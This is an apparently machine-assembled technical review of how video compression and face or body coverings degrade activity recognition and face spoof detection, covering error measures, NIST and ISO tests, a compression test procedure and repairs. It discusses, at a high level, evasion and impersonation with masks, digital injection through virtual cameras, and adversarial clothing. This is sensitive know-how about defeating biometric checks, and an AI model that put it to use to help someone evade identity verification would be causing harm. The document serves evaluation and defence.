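# Video compression and face or body coverings: how they defeat activity recognition and spoof detection, and how to test and defend against them

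## What the systems decide and how their errors are counted

Automated video analysis uses software to draw conclusions about people from camera footage. Police forces and site operators run it on surveillance cameras, while banks and government services run it on customers' phones to verify the identity of people opening accounts. The software makes up to four kinds of decision. A person detector draws a box around each person in a frame and gives the box a confidence score. Activity recognition assigns a video clip to a class of human action, such as running or fighting. Face matching compares a face with a stored picture and decides whether both show the same person. Spoof detection decides whether the face before the camera is genuine or an attack, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. The term for this in standards is presentation attack detection, and vendors call it liveness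 detection.

Lossy compression, which shrinks video by throwing away detail, and coverings of the face or body can both make all of these decisions less reliable. People may cover themselves innocently or to defeat the system, but nobody intends compression as an attack. Published figures on the damage are hard to compare because researchers count errors in different ways and at different points in the processing.

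### From the camera to a decision

A camera captures perhaps 30 frames a second, which is far too much data to send or store raw, so a codec such as H.264 compresses the video by discarding detail. A network carries the compressed stream to a decoder, which rebuilds the frames before the software analyzes them. The rebuilt frames have often lost much of the original detail. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 spoof-detection algorithms for the US standards institute NIST, using videos with compression ratios of 30:1 to 50:1. They considered this realistic for systems that receive footage from elsewhere instead of reading the sensor directly.

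More information is lost when software skips frames after decoding. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that runs five tasks, including face recognition and action recognition, on the same camera streams. The source delivered 30.1 frames a second, and the software skipped 63.2% of them to keep up, leaving about 11 frames a second.

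The decisions also depend on one another. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a chain of components built to flag children in workplace footage. A detector locates people and faces in every frame, and an age estimator runs only on people whose faces were detected. A tracker joins the detections over time, and a final stage discards any track visible for less than 3.5 seconds. If the detector misses someone throughout the footage, the age estimator never runs on that person, and the human reviewer at the end of the chain has no record of them to check. An activity recogniser that processes the whole frame is less vulnerable to this failure because it does not need a box around the person first.

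Studies rarely measure directly how much a weak early stage lowers final accuracy. *Egocentric Action Recognition with Objects and Vision-Language Affordances* (2026) does so for objects in first-person video. Its model named the right action 68.4% of the time with boxes drawn by human annotators and 49.0% with boxes from an automatic detector. Objects the detector missed account for 7.3 of the 19.4 points lost, and boxes around objects that played no part in the action account for 9.2. The sizes of these losses will not carry over to people on a surveillance camera. But surplus boxes did more harm than missing ones, which matters because the obvious way to recover missed objects is to accept boxes with lower confidence, and that can add surplus ones. In a small example from *Contextual Self-paced Learning for Weakly Supervised Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2025), a lower threshold recovered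 a person the detector had missed but also produced overlapping boxes that took another processing step to remove.

Face systems can also fail before they compare any faces. In a US Department of Homeland Security test, some of the selfie-matching products began to fail when cropping the portrait out of the identity document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, and the face comparison can't go well after that. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to combine a spoof detector with a matcher. In the serial arrangement, the spoof detector runs first and only faces it accepts go on to matching. In the parallel arrangement, both run together and the system combines their scores. A false alarm ends the session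 in the serial arrangement, so a customer in a medical mask can be turned away even if the matcher handles such masks well. In the parallel arrangement, a strong match can in principle make up for a poor spoof score, which helps that customer but also helps an impostor wearing a realistic mask.

### Accident and attack

Whether something counts as an attack depends on its purpose. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing spoof detectors, defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture device with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. A bona fide, or genuine, presentation is one made in the way the system's policy intends. A low bitrate (few bits per second of video) that results from limited budgets or bandwidth is not an attack, and neither is a medical mask worn for health.

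However, a camera cannot show why someone has covered their face. Ngan and colleagues included ordinary surgical and fabric masks among their evasion attacks, so an algorithm scored well by flagging them. In a clinic that permits masks, the same flag would count as an error. To interpret a spoof-detection figure that involves masks, readers need to know which mask policy the testers assumed.

The distinction between accidents and attacks also determines what a test can establish. A tester can estimate the rate of accidental errors by recording a few weeks of footage at the bitrates the site uses, with whatever the public wears, and that estimate will be about right for the following month. It doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker looks for conditions the sample left out.

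Attackers on face systems attempt either impersonation or evasion. Impersonation means trying to be taken for a particular other person, for example to get into that person's bank account. Evasion means trying not to be recognised as oneself, for example to get past a casino's watchlist. (The standard's terms for these attackers are impostor and concealer.) Ngan and colleagues reused their impersonation artefacts in the evasion test, reasoning that someone who looks like another person no longer looks like themselves. However, algorithms built to detect impersonation generally did better on those artefacts than algorithms built to detect evasion. A good result on impersonation is therefore poor evidence of how well an algorithm detects evasion, even when the physical object is the same.

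Person detectors and activity recognisers do not identify individuals, so an attacker cannot fool them by impersonating someone. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a survey of attacks that people can wear or carry, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) count an attack on a person detector as successful when the software misses the person or labels them as something else. They distinguish attacks that must produce a specific wrong answer from attacks that succeed with any wrong answer.

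All of these reach the software through the lens, whereas digital injection bypasses it. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the catalogue entry for a 2024 European technical specification, defines injection as replacing the sample captured by the device with another one before the software extracts features from it. The attacker feeds a prepared video into the data flow behind the camera, for example through a virtual camera that is hard for the app to distinguish from a real one. The ISO/IEC standard covers only presentations to the capture device, and the NIST evaluation also left out injection.

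So a spoof detector with an excellent record against masks and photographs may never have been tested against injection. It might catch an injected fake by its appearance, and the European specification allows spoof detection as one defence, but that ability needs a separate test. Presentation attacks are mostly manual, whereas an attacker who has injected data once can repeat the attack in volume, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The international counterpart to the European specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication.

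### The error measures

A spoof detector can be wrong in two directions. The attack presentation classification error rate, APCER, is the share of attacks it accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate, BPCER, is the share of genuine presentations it rejects as attacks. Both follow from a score and a threshold. In the NIST test each algorithm returned a number between −1 (certainly genuine) and +1 (certainly an attack), and for a threshold T:

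BPCER(T) = genuine presentations scoring T or higher ÷ all genuine presentations

APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T ÷ all attacks

Raising T lets through more genuine users and more attacks, while lowering it lets through fewer of both. If the two groups' scores overlap, no setting improves both error rates. The trade-off can be steep. Against a type of attack that NIST chose not to name, one algorithm in the NIST results missed 13% of attack images at the threshold where it rejected 1% of genuine ones. At the stricter threshold where it missed only 1% of attacks, it rejected 20.7% of genuine images. Both pairs of figures describe the same software, and a vendor who reports only one error rate from either pair tells the buyer very little. Ngan and colleagues suggest fixing BPCER where queues are the main worry, as at automated border gates, and fixing APCER where fraud is expensive, as with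 bank accounts.

Some images produce no answer because the software crashes or skips them. NIST counted every such failure as a detected attack. This raises BPCER when the face is genuine and lowers APCER when it is not, so frequent failures make an algorithm look more secure but less convenient to use. Excluding the failures would give different error rates for the same run.

An average over all kinds of attack can hide a complete failure against one of them. ISO/IEC therefore define APCER separately for each species of attack, meaning artefacts made by one method. They illustrate the reason with two hypothetical systems, each tested on 100 presentations from each of ten species. System 1 stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so its overall detection rate is 90%. System 2 stops 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker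 who learns of the tenth species can get through it every time.

Small samples also make measured error rates less reliable. NIST had only ten videos of silicone masks. An algorithm that caught all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming the videos are independent.

APCER also doesn't measure how often an impostor gets in, which is what a bank cares about. In the serial arrangement, an impostor has to pass the spoof detector and then match the victim's picture, so the rate of successful break-ins for a species can be lower than its APCER but never higher. The standard has a separate full-system measure for this rate, and other measures for concealers.

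The most important measure of how coverings affect face matching is the false non-match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that the software fails to match. A false non-match can delay an honest traveller at a passport gate or let a wanted person go undetected in a watchlist search.

Research on person detectors and activity recognisers usually reports an attack success rate, the share of test images or clips in which the attack achieves its stated aim. No standard defines this rate, so each study picks its own aim, confidence threshold and unit. A garment that hides its wearer in 60% of frames, for example, may not hide them in any complete clip, because a tracker needs to find the person only some of the time. The rate also needs a baseline, because detectors return some empty frames even without an attack, and a study that attributes all of them to the clothing overstates its effect.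 *PrivHAR-Bench* (2026) ran a person detector over 1,932 ordinary clips and discarded detections with confidence below 0.5. On average, the detector found someone in 94.7% of a clip's frames and nobody in the other 5.3%, though some of those frames may have had nobody in view.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Estimating a workload from error rates requires knowing how common attacks are. Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions, 1% of them are attacks, and its spoof detector has an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER of 0.5%. These are good rates. The best passive system in a US government test had the same APCER and a BPCER below 0.5%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

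Of 10,000 sessions, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are genuine. The detector misses 1.7% of the attacks, so about 2 pass and 98 raise an alarm. It also rejects 0.5% of the genuine sessions (its BPCER), which adds about 50 false alarms. Staff therefore see about 148 alarms, and a third of them are false, even though the detector rejects only one genuine session in 200.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are attacks, the false share of alarms is (1 − p) × BPCER ÷ [(1 − p) × BPCER + p × (1 − APCER)]. The result swings widely with p, which most operators can only guess at:

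| Attacks among 10,000 sessions | Attacks that pass | Genuine users rejected | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 0.2 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 (1%) | 1.7 | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 17 | 45 | 4% |

The detector is the same in every row. Where attacks are very rare, staff may get used to overriding alarms, and then the measured APCER no longer describes the service as a whole. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same mix of methods as the testers. If they settle on one species that always works, all 100 pass.

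### What a clean-video figure leaves out

Papers and brochures most often quote accuracy on good footage. Nguyen and colleagues cite 98.69% for the leading action recogniser of the time on UCF101, a standard set of 13,320 short clips. Their survey also collects physical attacks on person detection, tracking, identification and action recognition. The UCF101 score is an average over one set of clips in which nobody was trying to mislead the model, and it does not measure how fast accuracy falls as the picture gets worse.

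Performance can fall abruptly, and the clearest demonstration involves lighting. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial spoof detectors on selfies of genuine volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had tuned their products in advance to reject 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven of the nine kept BPCER below 3% on every phone, but in near-darkness only one did. One product rejected no genuine users in office light but 66% of them in near-darkness on its worst phone, which a buyer could not have predicted from the office-light result.

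The thresholds stayed the same, but dim pictures shifted the scores, so a threshold chosen for good pictures was no longer suitable. Compression and coverings also change the picture that reaches the software, so they could plausibly shift scores too, but direct tests are needed to measure how much. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical product with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would have a BPCER of 5.4% in low light. In the 10,000-session example, with APCER held at 1.7%, that change would add considerably to the workload by raising the number of rejected customers from about 139 to about 535 and the share of alarms that are false from 59% to 84%. It is unknown whether APCER would stay the same, because the volunteers presented no attacks.

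Error rates measured on clean data are even less useful for judging deliberate attacks, and rates measured under attack also have limits. ISO/IEC warn that error rates measured on one set of artefacts cannot be assumed to apply to another, and that a different laboratory may not reproduce them. An APCER above zero proves that an attack species can work, but a more practised tester or attacker might make it work more often.

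## Testing and repairing activity recognition on compressed video

Compression is easy to test for, because a tester can encode the same clips at many settings and count how many of the model's answers change. Most studies that do this find that accuracy barely changes over a wide range of settings and then falls steeply. The setting where the fall begins varies much more between studies, because it depends on the encoder, the model, and whether the actions differ in how they look or how they move.

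### How H.264 discards detail

H.264 saves space because most of a frame resembles something the decoder has already rebuilt. The encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which it can split into smaller ones, and predicts each block. It can predict from neighbouring pixels in the same frame, or copy a patch from another frame and store a motion vector, which records how far the patch has shifted. It then subtracts the prediction from the real block. The difference, called the residual, is close to zero if the prediction was good.

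Next, the encoder applies a frequency transform to small squares of the residual, which turns the pixel differences in each square into coefficients. One coefficient gives the square's average level, and the others give the strength of coarser and finer patterns within it. Almost all the loss happens in the next step, quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. A final, lossless stage packs these numbers into as few bits as possible, with zeros taking up very little space.

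The quantisation parameter (QP) sets the step size. It runs from 0 to 51, and the step doubles every 6:

step = 2^((QP − 4) ÷ 6)

The quantization step is 8 at QP 22 and 64 at QP 40. For a coefficient of 21 at QP 22, 21 ÷ 8 is about 2.6, which rounds to 3. The decoder rebuilds the coefficient as 3 × 8 = 24, so the pattern comes back slightly too strong. At QP 40, 21 ÷ 64 is about 0.3, which rounds to 0, and the pattern is lost. With plain rounding, every coefficient smaller than 32 becomes 0 at this setting. Real encoders often bias their rounding towards zero to save bits, so they lose a little more. At QP 22, for example, the 2.6 might become 2 and be rebuilt as 16.

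Many tests set the constant rate factor (CRF) instead of QP. CRF targets roughly constant visual quality and lets the encoder vary QP between frames and blocks, so CRF 40 and QP 40 are different settings even though both scales end at 51. CRF values for H.264 and its successor H.265 aren't interchangeable either.

Fine patterns tend to have small coefficients, so skin, fabric and grass lose their texture first. The encoder also rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks can come back at slightly different brightness and leave a visible grid. H.264 smooths the block edges, which replaces some of the grid with blur. Damage to movement is harder to see in a still frame. When a block's whole residual rounds to zero, the decoder shows the copied patch unchanged, and a small movement that the motion vector missed, such as fingers closing on a handle, disappears from the video. The same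 rounding erases the faint colour changes that video pulse detection depends on, and some defences against adversarial clothing use it to erase the printed pattern.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training* that these copies form chains. An I frame is self-contained, a P frame copies from earlier frames, and a B frame can copy from earlier and later ones. A group of pictures (GOP) runs from one I frame to the next. A long GOP saves space, but an error in one frame can spread to all the frames that copy from it.

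Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, tested how compression affects three models that estimate optical flow, meaning how far each pixel moves between two frames. They compared each model's estimates on compressed street scenes with its estimates on the originals. The estimates stayed fairly stable up to QP 15, then moved steadily further from those on the originals. In one clip at QP 35, the estimated motion was badly wrong for the plain road surface but about right for a car and a cyclist. By QP 50 it was wrong for them too.

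### The 2022 baseline

Otani, Hashiguchi and colleagues (2022) tested action recognition on H.264 video in *Performance Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on Low Quality Videos*, the most useful starting point for later work. They took 19,880 validation clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips covering 400 human actions. They shrank the larger clips to 360 pixels on the shorter side and re-encoded every clip at CRF 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with GOPs of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 12 frames. Then they ran five models on the re-encoded clips without retraining the models. X3D-M, 3D ResNet and SlowFast are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the frames. TimeSformer and Video Swin are transformers, which cut the clip into patches and weigh the patches against one another.

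With a GOP of 12, the models named the right action for this percentage of clips:

| Model | Original | CRF 30 | CRF 40 | CRF 50 | Share of accuracy kept at CRF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D-M | 64.9 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 35.9 | 55% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 30.9 | 49% |
| SlowFast-101 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 36.0 | 54% |
| TimeSformer | 77.4 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 55.3 | 72% |
| Video Swin-B | 73.6 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 49.4 | 67% |

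With GOPs above 5, accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point at CRF 30. At CRF 40, it fell by more than 5 points for every model except TimeSformer, which lost about 4.5. At CRF 50, the convolutional networks kept roughly half their accuracy and the transformers about 70%. The losses also varied by action. For X3D-M, no class lost much accuracy below CRF 30. At CRF 40, some classes dropped sharply while a few improved, and at CRF 50 almost all dropped sharply.

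Otani and colleagues saw no significant visual change up to CRF 40, but most models had already lost 5 points at that level. An installer who lowers the bitrate until the image starts to look bad may therefore have lowered it too far.

At CRF 40, X3D-M lost 18 points with a GOP of 1, where every frame is self-contained, and only 5 with a GOP of 12, even though the clips with a GOP of 1 took up more space (10.3 GB against 5.9 GB). This is surprising, because errors can't spread between self-contained frames. A likely reason is that the x264 encoder, which Otani and colleagues used, spends extra bits on areas that later frames will copy, and with a GOP of 1 there are no such areas. The finding may not carry over to other encoders. *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2020) cites earlier work on MPEG video in which shorter GOPs helped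 action recognition.

YouTube had already compressed the clips in the "original" column before they were added to a dataset, and Reich and colleagues note that the strength of that compression varies from clip to clip. The file sizes also suggest earlier compression, since re-encoding at CRF 20 reduced them by only about a tenth and re-encoding at CRF 10 more than doubled them. Otani and colleagues therefore measured the loss from a second round of compression, using models trained on footage that had already been compressed once. The loss relative to uncompressed camera footage could well be larger, because the first round removed detail before the models could learn from it.

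### Actions that depend on movement

Kinetics-400 is a forgiving test in another way, because the setting often reveals the action. A swimming pool suggests swimming whatever the swimmer's arms are doing. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) compared Kinetics-400 with Something-Something V2 (SSv2), a set of clips in which people do simple things with everyday objects. Many SSv2 classes differ only in direction, such as pulling something from left to right or from right to left. In the paper's supplementary tables, no model lost more than 8% of its accuracy when Kinetics clips were played backwards, but all four models lost more than half of theirs on reversed SSv2 clips.

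Their compression tests used JPEG, MPEG-1 and MPEG-2 at five strengths each. They did not include H.264. For the four models they ran on both datasets, this is the share of clean accuracy that remained under MPEG-2, averaged over the five strengths:

| Model | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 86% | 41% |
| SlowFast | 85% | 39% |
| X3D | 83% | 73% |
| TimeSformer | 89% | 67% |

SlowFast and X3D looked equally robust on Kinetics but were far apart on SSv2. I hesitate to attribute the whole gap between the datasets to movement, because three of the four models also lost more on SSv2 under plain pixel noise. The exact compression settings aren't stated, so nobody can translate the averages into a CRF or a bitrate.

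The share of accuracy a model keeps under compression can also make a weak model look better than it is. On UCF101, a 3D ResNet trained from scratch kept 80% of its accuracy under MPEG-2, while one pretrained on Kinetics kept only 63%. But the pretrained model was still slightly more accurate on the compressed video. The two robustness scores that Schiappa and colleagues give imply that its accuracy fell from about 81% to 51%, while the other model's fell from about 60% to 48%. A buyer therefore needs to know a model's actual accuracy at the bitrate in question.

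Two other studies on UCF101 seem to disagree about how compression affects motion information. Pourreza, Ghodrati and Habibian (2019), in *Recognizing Compressed Videos*, compared a single-frame network with one that takes 16 frames at a time. With H.265 video at 12.6 kilobits per second, an extremely low rate, the single-frame network lost 45.5 points and the 16-frame network lost 19.8. They concluded that compression leaves motion relatively intact. Poyser and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a two-stream model, in which one network processes frames and another processes optical flow. Between CRF 23 and CRF 40, the frame network fell from 78.9% to 74.6% and the flow network from 70.1% to 39.0%.

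The results can be reconciled. A network with 16 frames has 16 chances to recognise a pool or a horse, so its resilience needn't come from movement. The flow network has only movement, estimated from damaged frames. However, most of its drop, 25 points, came between CRF 23 and CRF 25, where the quantisation step grows by only about a quarter, so part of the drop may come from a difference in how the flow was computed. A site that needs to tell a hug from a fight should still assume that its task is closer to SSv2 than to Kinetics until its own test shows otherwise.

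### Newer models

Recent video transformers recognize activities well when bits are plentiful. *CFE-PPAR* (Lin, Imaizumi and Kiya, 2026) is mainly about encryption, but it also tests ViViT, a video transformer, on unencrypted UCF101 clips. ViViT scored 92.9% without compression. At 0.40 bits per pixel, it scored 92.2% with ordinary H.264, 87.0% with H.264 limited to prediction within each frame, and 81.1% with Motion-JPEG, which stores every frame as a separate picture. This comparison is fairer than one at equal CRF because all three methods used about the same number of bits. The results support the view that copying between frames helps recognition by leaving more bits for detail.

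But 0.40 bits per pixel is a high rate. A full-HD camera at 25 frames a second would need about 21 megabits per second to reach it, and at 4 megabits per second it has only about 0.08 bits per pixel. Large frames can manage with fewer bits per pixel than small ones, but results at 0.40 are still weak evidence about cameras that run near 0.08.

Compression seems to affect multimodal language models, which take a video and a written question, even less. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) re-encoded the clips behind 600 multiple-choice questions with H.264 at CRF 18 to 38. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model released in 2024, fell from 61.1% to 60.2% overall and from 68.0% to 66.8% on action recognition. Two other models of similar size also stayed within about 1% of their starting accuracy.

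Lee rightly calls this an illusion of robustness. Between 10% and 13% of the answers changed somewhere in the sweep, but the improvements and the new errors cancelled out. Many questions could be answered without the video. When Lee replaced it with a black screen, Qwen2-VL's score on action recognition fell by only 21 points, so there was little for compression to damage. Answers that did depend on the picture were more likely to change. The models also gained almost nothing from the order of the frames, so the result isn't evidence of robustness on tasks that depend on movement.

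The test was also small, with 100 questions in the action recognition category. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the measured change in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is larger than the 5-point loss that Otani and colleagues found at CRF 40. The sweep stopped at CRF 38, just short of the range where the older classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply.

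### A test procedure

Testing first requires clean source footage. Public datasets are unsuitable for the final test because their videos are already compressed. A tester should stage the actions that matter at the site and record them at the camera's highest-quality setting. For part of their study, Pourreza and colleagues instead shrank high-quality 1080p clips to 640 by 360, which hides most of the earlier artefacts. That is acceptable for comparing models, but it also removes the small, distant figures that a surveillance system must handle.

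Next, the tester should run the footage through the encoder that the site will use, because laboratory settings differ from those in a camera. Reich and colleagues, for example, switched off the features that let an encoder vary quality across a frame. Many cameras also hold the bitrate steady instead of the quality, so QP rises when crowds, rain, or sensor noise in low light make the scene harder to compress. A fight in a crowd at night may therefore be compressed more heavily than anything else the camera records, and a test on a quiet corridor at the same nominal bitrate would miss that. The tester can detect this by logging the actual QP alongside the bitrate.

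The sweep of bitrates should start well above the planned setting and continue until recognition fails. Evenly spaced steps waste effort, so a coarse pass can find where accuracy begins to drop and a second pass can take smaller steps around that point. Otani and colleagues tested no setting between CRF 40 and 50, and their convolutional models went from a modest loss of accuracy at 40 to losing half of it at 50. The site should operate some distance above the bitrate where the drop begins, because accuracy starts to fall at a higher bitrate when the scene is busier.

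Lower bitrates often come with lower resolution, and the two losses need different remedies. To separate them, the tester encodes each clip at full size and at reduced size, with a lossless and a compressed version of each. The accuracy gap between the two lossless versions is the loss from lower resolution, and the gap between the lossless and compressed versions at the same size is the loss from compression. Otani's experiment allows part of this comparison because its CRF 0 setting is lossless. X3D-M scored 64.9% on the originals, 65.0% on the reduced lossless clips and 59.7% on the reduced clips at CRF 40, so compression accounts for the entire loss. Reducing the clips did not lower accuracy there because the model shrinks its input to 256 pixels anyway. It could lower accuracy a great deal in a system that first cuts out a distant person and enlarges them. At a fixed bitrate, reducing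 the picture can help, since each remaining pixel gets more bits.

All other processing, including any frame skipping, should be the same as in actual use. If a person detector runs before the recogniser, it needs its own score, because compression can harm detection more than classification. Reich and colleagues found that medium-strength JPEG compression clearly worsened object detection, while image classifiers still performed well.

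Results should be broken down by class and should include false alarms as well as misses. Pourreza and colleagues found that, at 12.6 kilobits per second, 98 of 101 actions became harder for the single-frame network to recognise, while walking on the hands, hitting a speed bag and swimming breaststroke became easier. Those three became easier only because the network had started to assign all sorts of blurred clips to them, which also gave them the most false positives. If "fighting" were such a class at a real site, its detection rate would rise as the picture got worse, and so would the number of needless call-outs.

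Testing the same clips at every compression setting makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a model classifies 300 clips at two bitrates, and at the lower one 15 clips change from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3.3 percentage points. If the bitrate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the loss is probably real. A test that used a different set of 300 clips at each bitrate would probably miss it.

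Tests should count clips that fail to decode separately from wrong answers. In one category of Lee's test, 30 of 50 clips at CRF 38 failed to decode, and the software scored the missing answers as wrong. Accuracy on the 20 clips that decoded was no worse than before. Every test of a multimodal model should also include a run with a black screen in place of the video, to show how much of the score the video could affect.

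### Repairs

The simplest repair is to send more bits, and the extra data this requires is the baseline for judging other repairs. In Otani's experiment, going from CRF 40 to CRF 30 about doubled file sizes and recovered 3.5 to 5 points, most of the loss. Running the recogniser in the camera, before encoding, avoids the problem altogether if the hardware is powerful enough. Other repairs make sense mainly where neither option is possible.

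**Training on compressed video.** Otani and colleagues trained their models further on clips at a given CRF and tested them at the same CRF. At CRF 40, the retrained models scored 2.1 to 4.2 points below versions trained and tested on the original clips. Without retraining, the gap was 4.4 to 5.8 points. However, only TimeSformer became more accurate on the compressed clips than it was before retraining, rising from 73.0% to 74.8%. X3D-M fell from 59.7% to 56.3%, and SlowFast from 60.9% to 50.4%. Compression can't be the cause, because further training on the original clips hurt these two networks about as much. The short training run itself seems to have damaged them, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on compressed video helps convolutional networks.

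Poyser and colleagues found that retraining their two-stream model at CRF 40 lowered its score from 70.9% to 67.1%. The frame network improved slightly, but the flow network dropped from 39.0% to 9.3%, seemingly because it could learn almost nothing from the damaged motion. Retraining helped only at CRF 50, where it raised the combined score from 41.5% to 56.2%. They suggest retraining the frame network alone, which they had not yet tried. The benefit was much clearer for object detection in still images. At a JPEG quality of 15, retraining raised a detector's average precision from 0.545 to 0.647, compared with 0.703 on nearly undamaged images. For a system that begins with a person detector, it might be best to retrain that detector first.

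Retraining requires the original training data and a lot of computing power, and someone who bought the product usually has neither. The training footage also has to be damaged in ways that resemble what the system will encounter in use. When Schiappa and colleagues trained models on noise, rotation and disordered frames, the convolutional networks often became more robust to natural changes in the footage, but the transformer MViT got worse.

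Compressing training data to save storage is less of a worry. Song and colleagues trained robot-control models on video about 100 times smaller than the originals and found no statistically significant change in the robots' success rate. They also trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small multimodal model, and found that compression needn't lower its accuracy as long as quality stayed high. Neither result shows how well a model performs on a poor live stream.

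**Enhancing frames before recognition.** Here a second network cleans up the decoded video and the recogniser stays as it is. What the second network learns to optimise turns out to be decisive. Pourreza and colleagues trained one version to match the original pixels. A second version had to match the features that an image-recognition network extracts (perceptual loss), and a third also had to fool a network that tries to tell enhanced frames from real ones (adversarial loss). The table gives the percentage of clips recognised:

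| Recogniser and bitrate | No enhancement | Pixel loss | Perceptual loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame, 96.6 kb/s | 77.2 | 70.1 | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Single frame, 24.8 kb/s | 71.2 | 57.1 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Single frame, 12.6 kb/s | 36.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| 16 frames, 96.6 kb/s | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| 16 frames, 24.8 kb/s | 85.6 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| 16 frames, 12.6 kb/s | 68.1 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 69.6 |

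The network trained to match pixels scored best on the usual measure of picture quality but gave the worst recognition. Such a network keeps pixel errors small by smoothing the image, which removes texture that the recogniser was using. A vendor's picture-quality score for "enhanced" video is therefore no evidence of how well a system will recognise activities in it.

The other two versions helped the single-frame network a little and did almost nothing for the 16-frame one except at the very lowest bitrates. Raising the bitrate helped more than enhancement did. Going from 24.8 to 48.1 kilobits per second took the single-frame network from 71.2% to 75.3%, whereas the best enhancement at 24.8 reached 72.1%. Enhancement also means running another network on every frame, and Pourreza and colleagues trained a separate one for each bitrate. If a stream's quality varied, the system would have to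 keep choosing the right one.

**Codecs that preserve detail for recognition.** Tian, Lu and colleagues kept H.264 and added a small second stream (*A Coding Framework and Benchmark towards Compressed Video Understanding*, 2022). A network at the camera compares the original video with the compressed version and encodes some of what H.264 lost, especially edges. A network at the receiving end uses that stream to restore the frames. The recogniser doesn't have to change, and the codec's designers don't need access to it.

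The gains were large for some models. On UCF101 at 0.08 bits per pixel, TSM, a convolutional network, reached 61.2% accuracy with plain H.264 and 85.9% with the second stream, compared with 94.0% on the original clips. Averaged over the bitrates tested, TSM gained 21 points on Kinetics-400, equivalent to using 46% fewer bits for the same accuracy. TimeSformer, which already copes better with compression, gained 2 points on UCF101 and 6 on HMDB51, a set of clips covering 51 actions. On two datasets where movement matters more, TSM gained only about 6 points.

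Tian and colleagues play down that last result, arguing that most actions of interest in surveillance depend on appearance, such as spotting a weapon. They offer no data for this, and the argument would not apply to a fist fight. They also tested only strong compression, using plain H.264 at CRF 35 to 47. Most of Otani's models lost less than a point at CRF 30, so the second stream would have little to recover at that setting.

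The practical obstacle is that the camera has to run a neural network and decode its own output to see what was lost, which most installed cameras can't do. Training took about five days on eight graphics cards, although one training run served all the recognisers. Fully learned codecs, which replace H.264 altogether, need even more computation. Reich and colleagues list this, the lack of an agreed standard and weak control over bitrate as the reasons such codecs weren't yet practical in 2024. A less drastic option keeps standard H.264 and changes only how the encoder allocates bits, for instance by using a lower QP around people. Any ordinary decoder can play the result, but Reich and colleagues point out that the existing method of this type was built around object detection.

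With multimodal models, a camera site can send numerical tokens instead of pixels. *Compressing AI Traffic* (2026) describes a system that splits the model in two. The first half runs near the camera and turns the video into tokens, which a standard method for compressing neural-network data then shrinks for transmission. On a video question test, accuracy stayed within a few points of the reference with the tokens about 99% smaller, but collapsed with a little more compression. The 99% is measured against the raw tokens, which are bulky, so it doesn't show that the method needs fewer bits than H.264 video would at the same accuracy. A site that sent only tokens would also have no footage for a guard to check when an alarm went off.

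## Checking spoof detection on compressed video

An activity recogniser can still tell swimming from boxing after a picture has lost most of its fine detail. A spoof detector depends more on that detail, because a good mask or photograph differs from a real face mainly in small details, which codecs tend to discard first. Face matching also needs little fine detail. According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), matchers typically work on face crops of about 100 by 100 pixels, so only very strong compression should hurt them, whereas some attack detectors examine individual pixels. A system may therefore keep matching faces correctly at a bitrate where its spoof detector has stopped working, and the matching results would not reveal the failure.

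### Which cues disappear first

Some cues indicate an artefact, such as a printed photograph or a screen. A printed photograph lacks the pores and fine colour variation of skin, and it may show dots of ink. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the grid of the camera sensor and produce wavy bands. Other cues indicate life, such as blinking or the faint colour change that each heartbeat causes in skin. Movement can indicate either, because the nose and ears of a real head shift by different amounts as it turns, while all parts of a flat photograph move together.

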